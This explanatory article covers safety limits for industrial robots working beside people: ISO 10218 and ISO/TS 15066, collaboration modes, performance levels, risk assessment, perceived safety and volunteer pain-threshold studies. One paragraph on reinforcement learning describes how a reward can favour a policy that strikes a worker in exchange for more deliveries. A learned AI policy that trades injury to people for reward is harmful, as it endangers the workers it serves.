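# Safety bounds for human-robot interaction: force, speed, distance and learned control

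## What the bounds are and who sets them

In industrial robotics, a safety bound is a limit on force, pressure, speed or distance that a robot must not cross when a person may be near. For example, a robot arm in a small factory cell might lift metal brackets out of a tray and hand them to a worker at a bench, with no fence between them. The arm can hit her shoulder if she leans in at the wrong moment, and the gripper can pin her hand if she rests it on the bench. The edge of a bracket can also cut her with a force that would be harmless from a padded surface.

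Safety bounds limit the arm's speed, its distance from the worker, and the force and pressure of any contact. Speed needs a limit because a faster arm hits harder and takes longer to stop. Distance needs one because the arm can't stop instantly and the worker keeps moving while it brakes. Force is how hard the arm pushes, and pressure is that force divided by the area it acts on. A push of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram sack, produces 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over ten square centimetres of padding, but 100 when it acts through one square centimetre of bracket. Not every cell needs every limit. Force and pressure limits matter much less if the arm always stops before the worker can reach it.

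The main rules come from ISO 10218, a standard set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Part 1 of the current edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for the manufacturer and treats the bare arm as an incomplete machine. Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* is for the integrator, the firm that adds the gripper, bench and program to turn the arm into a working cell. The standard supplies methods and limit values, which the integrator uses to work out what a particular arm may do at a particular bench. Part 2 also applies to the many factories that buy an arm and set it up themselves, though they may not realize it. Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that its requirements apply to the work of integration, whoever does it.

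Roberta Nelson Shea, who works for the robot maker Universal Robots, chaired the ISO working group behind the revision. She says the group had 160 members, most from manufacturers, integrators, accessory suppliers and users, and some from testing laboratories and universities. The firms that must meet the rules therefore played a large part in writing them, although health and safety bodies could also take part.

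ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that keep the public out and where the people present are working adults. It does not cover homes, hospitals or shops. It also does not cover hazards from the robot itself moving across the floor, which is one reason walking humanoids need further standards.

### Four ways of sharing the space

For most of the history of industrial robots, fences protected people by keeping them out while the arm ran. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification better known as ISO/TS 15066, describes four alternatives.

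With a safety-rated monitored stop, the arm stands still whenever a person is in the shared space, and a monitoring circuit checks that it does. In the bracket cell, the arm would bring the part to the bench and stop, then move again only after the worker had taken the part and stepped back. With hand guiding, the worker steers the arm through a control mounted on it, and the arm moves only on her command.

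Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) lets the worker and the robot move at the same time. A laser scanner or similar sensor tracks the worker's distance, and the robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before the worker can reach it. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows the arm to touch the worker, provided that the force and pressure stay below set limits. Designers meet these limits with low mass, rounded surfaces, low speed and controls that detect a collision.

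The 2025 edition keeps hand guiding, SSM and PFL as the types of collaboration and moves monitored standstill to the general list of safety functions. That seems the right place for it, since an integrator can use the same function in an ordinary fenced cell, and a stationary arm is not really collaborating with anyone. PFL has gained most in practice, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee. PFL cells usually have no fences, so a worker can reach into the arm's path without meaning to.

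Once contact is possible, it matters a great deal whether the body part can move away. In transient contact, the body part recoils. For example, when the robot's forearm strikes a worker's upper arm, the upper arm swings back, and the force peaks and falls within a fraction of a second. In quasi-static contact, the body part is trapped, like a hand caught between gripper and bench, and stays under load for as long as the robot keeps pressing. Inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, use a similar division, since the agency's technical manual lists collision hazards separately from crushing and trapping. A single movement can cause both kinds of contact, as when a descending gripper strikes a hand and then pins it.

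The standards set separate force and pressure limits for each of the two cases. Umbreit's rule of thumb is that pressure is usually the limiting factor at sharp tools and workpieces, while force is the limiting factor at broad surfaces such as the arm's housing.

### From the 2011 edition to the 2025 edition

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 defined collaborative operation. In 2016, ISO/TS 15066 added 33 pages of practical detail, including an annex of contact limits for each region of the body. In a note in the introduction, the committee said it expected the power and force values to change in later editions.

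In February 2025, ISO published new versions of both parts of ISO 10218, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO moved most of the requirements from the 2016 specification into Part 2, which is now 223 pages long. It still lists the 2016 specification as current and marks it for revision, and Nelson Shea expects the specification to become a standard in its own right.

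The contents list of Part 2 marks the annex on separation distance for SSM as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow that annex. The annex of contact limits for PFL is marked as informative, which means it is guidance. The main text has a clause on verifying biomechanical limits, so an integrator cannot ignore the subject, but the figures themselves have a weaker status than the distance formula.

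The change with the widest consequences is that an assessor now judges the whole application rather than the robot alone. The committee removed the term "collaborative robot" from both parts and replaced it with "collaborative application", which covers the robot, its tool, the workpiece and the task. Only that whole can pass as collaborative, although many people assume that a light, rounded arm, which they call a "collaborative robot" or "cobot", is safe as delivered. The introduction to BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British printing of Part 2, points out that a hot metal bolt can do harm despite being a small payload, while a box of paper tissues is a large payload that cannot. OSHA's manual similarly warns that arms carrying as little as 3 kilograms can look harmless and still end up in very dangerous applications. In the bracket cell, changing from plastic brackets to sheet metal could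 make a safe application unsafe even though the arm stayed the same.

Nelson Shea distinguishes the application from the robot cell. She defines the cell as the application together with whatever protects people from it, which can be a fence, a scanner, a light curtain or the safety functions inside the arm.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak machines and Class II is for all the rest, which Umbreit expects to be the large majority. Jacek Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the Class I ceilings as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. Manufacturers must establish the manipulator's maximum force with a test prescribed in a normative annex. A Class I robot can use less demanding safety controls, on the reasoning that a failure in so weak a machine does little damage. That reasoning holds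 for the bare arm but not for a Class I arm with a blade in its gripper, and Taczała is clear that the class describes the robot's design, not its use.

Two other additions are cybersecurity and a much longer list of safety functions. Cybersecurity belongs in a safety standard because an intruder could remove a protection by raising a speed limit over the network. Nelson Shea counts only a few safety functions in the 2011 version of Part 1 and more than 20 in the new one, and she thinks every robot manufacturer has gaps to close. Because much of the revision, according to her, spells out what careful readers already took to be implied, its greater length doesn't show how much safer new cells will be. Her example is the safety factor for lifting, which the old text never stated. As far as she knows, the omission never caused a problem.

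### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is a part of the control system that keeps a risk down and whose failure would immediately raise that risk. In an SSM version of the bracket cell, one such function relies on a scanner to detect the worker, a controller to determine whether she is too close, and drives and brakes to stop the arm, all of which must work for the function to work.

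Engineers grade such a chain by its performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest), based mainly on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would not act when needed; a fault that only halts the arm does not count. For level d, the probability is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. The upper limit equals one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous running, or about four a year across a thousand cells that each run 4,000 hours a year. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way before anybody notices the failure. Level b, the usual level for Class I robots, allows between three in a million and one in a hundred thousand per hour.

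The 2011 edition asked for level d across the board, together with an architecture called category 3, in which no single fault may disable the function. The 2025 edition has largely given up this blanket rule and assigns a default level to each function. Umbreit gives these examples from Part 2:

| Safety function | What it does | Required? | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | Always | c |
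| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that a protective device is there to control | Always | d |
| Enabling function | Brings about a protective stop | Under certain conditions | d |
| Reduced speed | Holds the robot to 250 mm/s or less | Always | d |

The emergency stop has the lowest level in the table because it is a backup. It helps only if somebody sees the danger and reaches the button in time, whereas a protective stop has to work without anyone's attention. Designers may depart from a default if they carry out a fuller risk assessment and document it. Umbreit calls the annex with these levels informative, but the contents list of Part 2 marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, so an integrator would be unwise to treat the defaults as suggestions.

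A performance level describes only how reliably a safety function works. If an integrator enters a speed limit that is too high, a level d function will reliably enforce that incorrect limit.

### When a standard becomes binding

ISO cannot compel anyone to follow ISO 10218. The standard becomes binding when a law refers to it, a regulator relies on it or a customer writes it into a purchase contract, and this varies by country.

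The American edition is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The prefix stands for the American National Standards Institute and the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body. The Canadian counterpart is CSA Z434. R15.06 is not US federal law. OSHA says on its *Robotics* page that it has no specific standards for the robotics industry, and it lists R15.06 among consensus standards, which it warns are not OSHA regulations. The page still describes the 2012 edition. American employers must still meet OSHA's general rules on machine guarding and isolating hazardous energy, which apply to robot cells as they do to other machines.

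European law gives the standard more weight without making it compulsory. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), in force since 7 September 2026, a product that follows the 2025 edition is presumed to meet the Machinery Directive requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another route, but must then provide its own evidence that the machine is safe. Intertek (2026), a testing company, notes that harmonised standards stay voluntary under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Directive in January 2027. National standards bodies in Europe must withdraw conflicting older standards by March 2027. BSI's edition includes a notice that compliance with the standard does not confer immunity from legal obligations.

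### Policies and rewards

So far, a programmer has written the movements of the arm in the bracket cell, so the integrator can repeat a movement and measure it. A growing number of robots instead follow a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, forces) to what it does next. One common way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning. The robot, usually in simulation at first, tries an action, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Over many thousands of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In the usual notation, training seeks the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer writes the extrinsic reward, for instance plus one for each bracket delivered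 and minus ten for each blow to the worker. Some methods add an intrinsic reward, a further score that may itself be learned. Because blows and brackets count toward the same sum, a policy that strikes the worker once and delivers eleven more brackets as a result can score higher than one that never touches her.

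## Choosing how to protect the person

An integrator can't set a limit for the bracket cell until someone decides what it should apply to. The cell needs a minimum distance if the arm must keep away from the worker, or a maximum force and pressure if the arm may touch her. The integrator can prevent contact, soften it, predict where the worker will be, or change the task so that she needs to be near the arm less often. Most cells combine several of these approaches.

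### What each option involves

A robot can avoid contact by reacting or by planning. Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017), in *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, treat the two separately, as safety through control and safety through motion planning. A controller might slow the arm when a scanner detects a worker. A planner chooses the path before the arm moves, and can route the arm behind a tray instead of past the worker's face.

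A light arm, padding, and joints that give way are the first steps in softening contact. Software can add to this through impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper held it to its path. With a virtual spring of 500 newtons per metre, a worker who holds the arm 10 centimetres off its path feels a steady push of about 50 newtons. A stiffer spring places the bracket more accurately but pushes harder.

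The arm can also stop or retreat once it detects a collision. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review from the University of Szeged, describes a detector by Zhang and colleagues that classifies contacts as accidental or intended in under 20 milliseconds, with 99.6% accuracy. That is fast enough, since an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels only 5 millimetres in 20 milliseconds. But with one contact an hour, an error rate of 0.4% means four errors in a thousand hours. Even if only one error in a hundred were dangerous, dangerous errors would occur at 40 times the highest failure rate that performance level d allows. A detector like this can make contact gentler, but the cell's safety shouldn't depend on it alone.

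Prediction gives the robot more time to react. Some methods estimate what the worker will probably do next, while others calculate everywhere she could be. Pereira and Althoff's method takes the second approach and deliberately overestimates the space a human arm may occupy. Gualtieri, Rauch and Vidoni (2021) list it under contact avoidance in *Emerging research fields in safety and ergonomics in industrial collaborative robotics*. But this space grows quickly. A hand that can move at 2 metres per second may be anywhere within a metre of its starting point after half a second, which covers most of a workbench. Estimating the worker's probable movement leaves the robot more room, but the estimate is most likely to be wrong when she does something unusual, such as lunging for a falling bracket.

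Changing the task needs the least technology and doesn't depend on a sensor working. The arm could put each bracket on a short slide and withdraw, so the worker's hand and the gripper are never in the same place. The integrator could also turn the tray so the cut edges face away from her, or leave enough space under the gripper that it cannot pin a hand against the bench.

### How researchers have sorted the options

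Lasota and colleagues sort safety methods into four classes: control, planning, prediction, and psychological factors. They count the psychological effects of an unpleasant interaction as harm. *Safety bounds in human robot interaction* (Zacharaki, Kostavelis and colleagues, 2020) uses five classes that mostly follow the parts of a robot: perception, cognition-enabled control, action planning, hardware, and societal and psychological factors. The separate hardware class is useful to an integrator because padding and low mass fit poorly into a scheme built around software. The paper also discusses risk assessment techniques and proposes a roadmap for building compliance into a robot's development.

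Gualtieri and colleagues looked only at industry. They began with 7,589 papers on human-robot collaboration from 2015 to 2018 and narrowed them to 55, of which 41 dealt with safety and 20 with ergonomics (six dealt with both). They divided the safety papers by whether a measure acts before contact (prevention) or after it (protection), and found more interest in prevention.

They also graded research themes by the number of papers and how that number changed over time. They rated motion planning for contact avoidance "crucial" and product and process design, which includes reshaping the task, "irrelevant" in all four of their clusters. These grades reflect what engineers publish, not what prevents injuries. A slide that keeps hands away from a gripper may work very well but give researchers little to publish.

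*Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) reviews 114 papers on whether people feel safe near robots, including drones and self-driving cars. The Szeged review covers 121 studies of humanoid robots from 2021 to 2025, 50 of them from 2025. Most concern physical safety, and comparatively few concern standards or cybersecurity. The review also cites Arents and colleagues, who found that more than half of the collaboration studies they examined named no safety standard and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures in their experiments. An integrator therefore can't assume that a method from a research paper is ready for a factory.

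| Survey | Scope | Classes | Gap or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasota and colleagues | Safe interaction in general | Control; motion planning; prediction; psychological factors | Speed, distance and appearance interact, so separate guidelines for each are hard to write |
| Zacharaki and colleagues | Service robots working with people | Perception; cognition-enabled control; action planning; hardware; societal and psychological factors | A roadmap for compliance during development |
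| Gualtieri and colleagues | 55 papers on industrial robots | Contact avoidance; contact detection and mitigation; physical ergonomics; cognitive and organisational ergonomics | Ergonomics is less mature than safety |
| Rubagotti and colleagues | 114 papers on perceived safety | Six types of robot | Researchers lack a shared terminology |
| *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* | 121 studies of humanoids | Physical safety; cybersecurity and software; standards; ethics and society | Few studies of standards; risk assessment methods need updating |

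These schemes classify methods but do not set bounds. Zacharaki and colleagues put "safety bounds" in their title, but they aim to organise the literature. Rubagotti and colleagues report the distances and speeds at which people in particular experiments felt at ease, but these values do not show what would cause injury. The surveys can help an integrator notice an option she had overlooked, but she still has to get the limit values from the standards.

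All these schemes also treat contact mainly as something to avoid or limit, but in some tasks contact is the purpose, so the robot cannot protect the person by keeping its distance. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) surveys robots for such tasks. It reports that reinforcement learning and learning from demonstration have become key techniques, and that researchers have paid little attention to ethics.

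### Perceived safety

A worker can be physically safe beside an arm and still be afraid of it. Continual stress harms her health, though the damage is harder to see than a bruise. Fear may also affect her physical safety, because a startled person can jerk her hand into something else. Guertler, Amin and colleagues (2022) note in *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems* that the standards focus on physical risks and give less consideration to psychological ones.

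Rubagotti and colleagues found four ways of measuring perceived safety. Most studies use questionnaires, such as the Godspeed series, in which people rate themselves on five-point scales between pairs of words like "anxious" and "relaxed". Some studies record bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. Others observe behaviour, usually how far a person stays from the robot. A few give people a handheld device to report discomfort as it happens.

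Each method has weaknesses. Questionnaires are cheap, but people usually fill them in after the event. People can't consciously control their skin conductance, but it also changes when muscles contract, so it is hard to use with someone who is lifting brackets. Kulić and Croft tried to detect negative feelings from the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown. This had worked in studies where people looked at pictures, but it provided no useful information when the stimulus was a moving robot arm. Combining methods gives a more reliable result, yet many of the studies relied on questionnaires alone.

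Studies broadly find that people feel safer when an industrial arm is small, slow, far away and predictable. Arai and colleagues measured skin conductance and asked people about fear and surprise. They concluded that an arm should stay at least 2 metres from a person and move no faster than 0.5 metres per second to avoid mental strain. A robot can't stay 2 metres away while handing someone a part, but Arai and colleagues also found that telling people in advance when the arm would move reduced the strain considerably. A signal light can give that warning in the bracket cell.

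An arm that gives way when pushed (a compliant arm) doesn't necessarily make people feel safe. In one study in the survey, people felt safer around Baxter, a two-armed robot, when its arms were stiffer, although a stiffer arm generally pushes harder in a collision. This may be because a stiff arm wobbles less and so looks more under control. Workers also can't see a force limit, so before contact, a low limit does little to reassure someone who doesn't know what the approaching arm will do.

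Kulić and Croft compared two motion planners that both steered around obstacles. One also chose paths that would keep the force of a possible collision low. People felt less anxious and surprised with that planner, especially at high speed.

People's responses to a robot vary a good deal. Koert and colleagues tested two ways of adapting an arm's motion to a person's predicted movements on 25 non-experts. Some felt safe with the method that changed the arm's timing, while others felt unsafe with it. Pollak and colleagues found that people were less confident and had higher heart rates when the robot started each operation than when they started it themselves. A button that lets the worker call for the next bracket is therefore worth considering, even if the risk assessment doesn't require one.

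Perceived safety is not evidence of actual safety. People feel safer when they have done the task before or heard about the robot's safety features, but neither makes the arm less dangerous. An integrator should control the physical risks before asking workers how they feel about a cell, and should not count their confidence as a protective measure.

### Assessing the risk at the bench

The procedure for choosing protective measures comes from ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing machinery risks. Its steps are easy to describe but take a good deal of judgement to carry out.

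The assessor first defines the machine's limits, such as what it does, where it stands, who uses it and what misuse is foreseeable. For the bracket cell, this includes the worker who reaches over the arm to free a stuck bracket because stopping it takes too long. The assessor then lists the hazards in every phase of use, including setup, cleaning and repair. Plant Engineering's *Safety assessments for robots and robotics* advises manufacturers to look for combinations of hazards too, and to repeat the assessment at each stage of development. *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation*, from the Australian state regulator SafeWork NSW, includes co-workers and visitors among the people concerned, which matters because someone walking past the bench knows much less about the arm than the worker does.

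For each hazard, the assessor then estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Universal Robots' *The risk assessment* splits likelihood into how often and how long people are exposed, how probable the hazardous event is, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, includes a decision tree that uses severity, exposure and avoidance to determine the level a safety function needs. If the worker takes a bracket every 30 seconds, the exposure is frequent, because the tree's guidance sets the threshold at about once every 15 minutes.

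If the padded forearm bumps her shoulder, the injury is slight, and she can probably step back from a slow arm, so the tree gives level b. If the cut edge of a bracket swings towards her eyes, the injury could be permanent, and at close range she has little chance of avoiding it. The tree then gives level e, which is stricter than the default level d for a protective stop in ISO 10218. The integrator could pay for a more reliable safety function. Alternatively, deep padded gripper jaws that covered the edge would reduce the worst likely injury to a bruise and the required level to c or lower.

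ISO 12100 prescribes an order for reducing risk. Designers first try to remove the hazard by changing the design. They then add safeguards such as scanners and protective stops, and rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. After each change, the assessor checks for hazards again, because a measure can create new ones. Deep jaws, for example, add weight and may trap a finger.

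Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre (2020) compared the safeguards in ISO/TS 15066 with hazard analysis practice and proposed a framework for choosing safeguards based on the results of the analysis. That seems to me a sound design principle, though a poor analysis can lead to a poor choice of safeguard.

The review of humanoid research reports that common techniques such as fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine into an accident, came from more static industrial settings and do not handle unpredictable human behaviour well. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether the worker "can avoid" a moving bracket, since that is a judgement.

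### Contact, distance or both

PFL suits the bracket cell well because the brackets are plastic and the arm is light. The worker stands at the bench all day and reaches into the arm's path every half minute, so contact is likely eventually. PFL needs no clear floor around the arm, and it lets the arm keep moving while she is close. Its main drawback is that an arm relying on PFL alone doesn't track where she is, so it has to move slowly even when nobody is near. Ignoring the time to speed up and slow down, a 1.5-metre path from tray to bench takes 6 seconds each way at 250 millimetres per second, compared with 1.5 seconds at 1 metre per second.

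SSM allows the higher speed while the worker is far enough away, and it can be used where a hazard makes contact unacceptable. But it needs reliable sensors and enough floor space for the arm to stop in time. It suits tasks that people approach only occasionally, such as refilling the tray once an hour. In the bracket cell, the worker is almost always within reach of the bench, so under SSM alone the arm would be stopped for much of the shift until she stepped back. People walking past could also stop it.

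A sharp tool or workpiece usually rules out power and force limiting (PFL) unless the integrator can cover the edge. If a bare edge 20 millimetres long and 1 millimetre wide presses on a hand with 100 newtons, the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre, 50 times the pressure from the same force spread over ten square centimetres of padding. Slowing the arm softens a blow but doesn't protect a trapped hand. Needles and blades pose the same problem, and a hot part can burn at any force.

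A heavy payload can make PFL impractical, though it doesn't strictly rule it out. The energy of a moving mass is half the mass times the square of its speed, so 10 kilograms moving at 250 millimetres per second carries about 0.3 joules. With another 90 kilograms in the gripper, the speed would have to fall to about 80 millimetres per second to keep the energy the same, and the trip to the bench would take 19 seconds. An arm that lifts 90 kilograms must also be able to exert about 900 newtons, which is dangerous if it traps someone. Consistent with this, Gualtieri and colleagues list several studies of heavy-duty car assembly under contact avoidance.

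Neither method deals with a load that falls. Universal Robots describes three categories of stop: category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops the robot with the power still on. If a gripper needs power to hold its load, cutting the power can drop the load on the worker's foot. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid is worse, because the robot itself may fall on the worker.

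Many cells work best with both methods. The arm moves fast near the tray while the scanner shows that the worker is out of reach, then slows to a PFL speed for the last stretch to the bench. If 1.2 metres of the path are fast and 0.3 metres are slow, each trip takes about 2.4 seconds instead of 6. Xu and colleagues, cited in the humanoid review, built a similar research system in which cameras slow the robot before a likely collision and touch sensors manage the force after contact.

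The combination has a weak point in the change from one method to the other. The arm must already have slowed to the PFL speed by the time the worker can touch it, and if the scanner fails, the arm must slow down or stop. For sheet-metal brackets, the integrator would also need the deep padded jaws or the slide that keeps the worker's hands away from the gripper. If the jaws can still close on her hand or press it against the bench, the integrator needs to know how much force and pressure a hand can take.

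## Setting the contact limit

If the gripper in the bracket cell traps the worker's hand against the bench, ISO/TS 15066 allows it to press with up to 140 newtons. The pressure on the back of her hand must also stay below about 190 newtons per square centimetre. These are biomechanical limits, the highest contact force or pressure allowed for a given part of the body. Some come from experiments on volunteers and others from older literature on injuries. Researchers disagree about whether the limits are too strict.

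### Limits for each part of the body

The specification sets one force limit for each of 12 body regions and pressure limits for 29 points within those regions. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the pressure limits beside its own measurements.

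| Body region | Quasi-static force (N) | Transient force (N) | Quasi-static pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | No value | Forehead 130, temple 110 |
| Face | 65 | No value | Chewing muscle 110 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | Muscle 140, lowest neck vertebra 210 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | Shoulder joint 160, lower spine 210 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | Breastbone 120, chest muscle 170 |
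| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 360 | 210 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 300 | Muscle 190, bone 220 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 180 to 190 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190 to 300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | Thigh 250, kneecap 220 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 260 | Shin 220, calf 210 |

For transient contact, the specification doubles the force and pressure limits, because people tolerate a brief load better than a lasting one. It has no transient limits for the skull, forehead or face. An integrator therefore has to lay out the cell so that the arm doesn't reach the worker's head, for instance by keeping its path below chest height.

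A contact must satisfy both the force limit and the pressure limit. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report from the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation, draw the combined rule as a line that rises with contact area and then goes flat. If p is the pressure limit, F the force limit and A the contact area, the permitted force is p × A when A is below F/p, because the pressure reaches its limit first, and F when A is larger. On the back of the hand, F/p is 140/190, or about 0.74 square centimetres, the area of a square less than 9 millimetres wide.

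One explanation for the need for two limits is that the spinal cord adds up signals from pain nerves. A few strong signals from a small, hard contact can exceed the pain threshold, and so can many weak signals from a large, soft one.

A bare bracket edge with an area of 0.2 square centimetres would reach the hand's pressure limit at 38 newtons even if it pressed evenly. Strictly speaking, the limits don't apply to an edge this sharp. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, note that the specification forbids sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, and that earlier work classed a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres as sharp. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026) describes tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), where researchers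 used a lightweight arm with tools such as screwdrivers, knives and needles on lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue.

### Where the figures came from

The force limits came first. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), traces them to DGUV's research institute, which searched the literature and databases for injuries from external loads. The institute's recommendations aimed to prevent bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton, so contact within the limits could still be quite painful. Behrens and colleagues call these limits preliminary.

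The pressure limits came from an experiment on pain at the University of Mainz. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metal firms. The team used an algometer, a machine that presses a plunger against the body and records the force. The plunger was square, 14 millimetres wide, with rounded edges. The team measured 29 points on the body, three times each. At most points the force rose by 5 newtons per second until the volunteer pressed a button to signal that pressure had just turned into pain.

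Pain thresholds varied widely among the volunteers. At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 9 newtons or less, and another tenth felt none until at least 26. Women had lower thresholds than men, and age made little difference. Metalworkers had higher thresholds at most of the points tested. Muttray and colleagues suggest that people sensitive to pain may avoid metalwork, and that small injuries may change how metalworkers judge pain.

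Pressing to the onset of pain did very little damage. In 12,047 measurements, the team saw 16 slight bruises (haematomas) in 10 people, and none appeared after only one measurement at a point. They concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for trapping and squeezing in healthy people, but cautioned against applying it to people who are ill.

The pressure readings are less convincing than the force readings. Pressure tends to peak at the corners of the plunger, but the sensor film could not cover the corners, so the team had to extrapolate. At the chewing muscle, the median peak pressure was 66 newtons per square centimetre, while dividing the median force by the plunger's whole area gives about 8. Behrens and colleagues at Fraunhofer repeated the test with the same kind of plunger on 11 people. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz values were nearly three times as high as theirs on average.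 On the abdomen, the Mainz figure was 335 newtons per square centimetre and the Fraunhofer figure was 49. Eleven people is a small group, but if the Fraunhofer measurements are more accurate, the standard's pressure limits are much too high for soft parts of the body.

### Why the limit is the third quartile

DGUV's researchers and the standards committee had to reduce a range of pain thresholds to a single number for each point. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) records that specific values from the Mainz distribution went into the standard. These were third-quartile values, so a quarter of the volunteers had higher thresholds. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) justifies this choice by the small number of mild injuries at that level.

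When the limit is set at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, three-quarters of them felt pain at or below it. Behrens and colleagues read the specification as ruling out any load beyond the onset of pain, and a contact at this limit would exceed that load for most people. The third quartile is defensible if slight pain is acceptable and injury starts well above the limit.

Their statistical model shows how much depends on the choice of percentile. In the model, the share q of people who feel pain at a force y is

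q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x)/α)),

where x is the proportion of men in the group, and β₀, β₁ and α are numbers fitted separately for each point on the body. For a blunt object pressing on the back of the hand, β₀ is 4.67, β₁ is zero and α is 0.28. Setting q to 0.75 gives a limit of 145 newtons, close to the standard's 140. A limit that only one person in ten would find painful is 58 newtons.

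The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 probably left the contact limits unchanged, since neither IBF Solutions nor The Robot Report mentions a new figure among the requirements carried over from the 2016 specification. *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, lists June 2025 as the start of work on a successor whose first part will cover biomechanical thresholds. An integrator should therefore check which edition a customer's contract names before copying any number from it.

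### Later measurements on volunteers

Later studies mostly place the onset of pain below the standard's limits. In 2022, Han and colleagues tested 40 healthy men in their twenties at the same 29 points. An operator slowly turned a hand wheel to press a probe against the body. Each man signalled when the pressure became painful, and the operator then kept pressing until the man could bear no more. The team used a small, hard probe to study pressure and a broad rubber one to study force.

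Behrens and colleagues tested 112 men and women at 28 points on the body and proposed a new set of limits. Their blunt probe was a foam disc 30 millimetres across. The table compares the two studies with the standard for quasi-static contact. The volunteer figures are third quartiles, in newtons, and Behrens and colleagues rounded theirs.

| Point on the body | Standard's limit | Onset of pain (Han and colleagues) | Most they could bear (Han and colleagues) | Proposed limit (Behrens and colleagues) |
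|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 111 | 413 | 110 |
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 36 | 110 | 40 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 50 | 246 | 80 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 37 | 149 | 60 |
| Pelvic bone | 180 | 67 | 178 | 90 |
| Forefinger pad | 140 | 157 | 529 | 150 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 96 | 460 | 150 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 87 | 261 | 140 |
| Shin | 130 | 94 | 384 | 150 |

At the breastbone, three-quarters of Han's volunteers felt pain by 50 newtons, little more than a third of the force the standard allows. At nearly every point, pain started below the limit and became unbearable above it. On the forefinger pad, however, pain started above the limit. At the pelvic bone, three-quarters of these young men had reached the most they could bear at a force just within the limit.

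The gap in the force figures is not very surprising, because the force limits were never based on pain. The gap in the pressure figures is harder to explain. The standard's limit of 250 newtons per square centimetre on the thigh muscle is supposed to be a pain threshold, but the corresponding figure from Han's volunteers was 71. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements at 15 points on 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50, with a contact area matching the Mainz plunger. The third quartile was 94 for the thigh and 234 for the back of the hand, the latter above the standard's 190. These results fit the Fraunhofer team's suspicion that the Mainz method overstated pressure on soft tissue.

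The studies also defined pain differently. Park and colleagues told their volunteers to stop at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. The Mainz volunteers stopped when they could only just feel pain. These two instructions would have produced different results even if the volunteers had been physically identical.

### Blows and contact size

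To test transient contact, Behrens and colleagues swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms at volunteers and raised its speed in small steps until a blow hurt. Sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds kept the volunteers from tensing their muscles in advance. With the blunt probe, the limit for a blow averaged 1.8 times the limit for trapping, which supports the standard's doubling of the trapping limit for blows. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. At the deltoid, the muscle over the shoulder, the proposed limits are 100 newtons for trapping and 110 for a blow.

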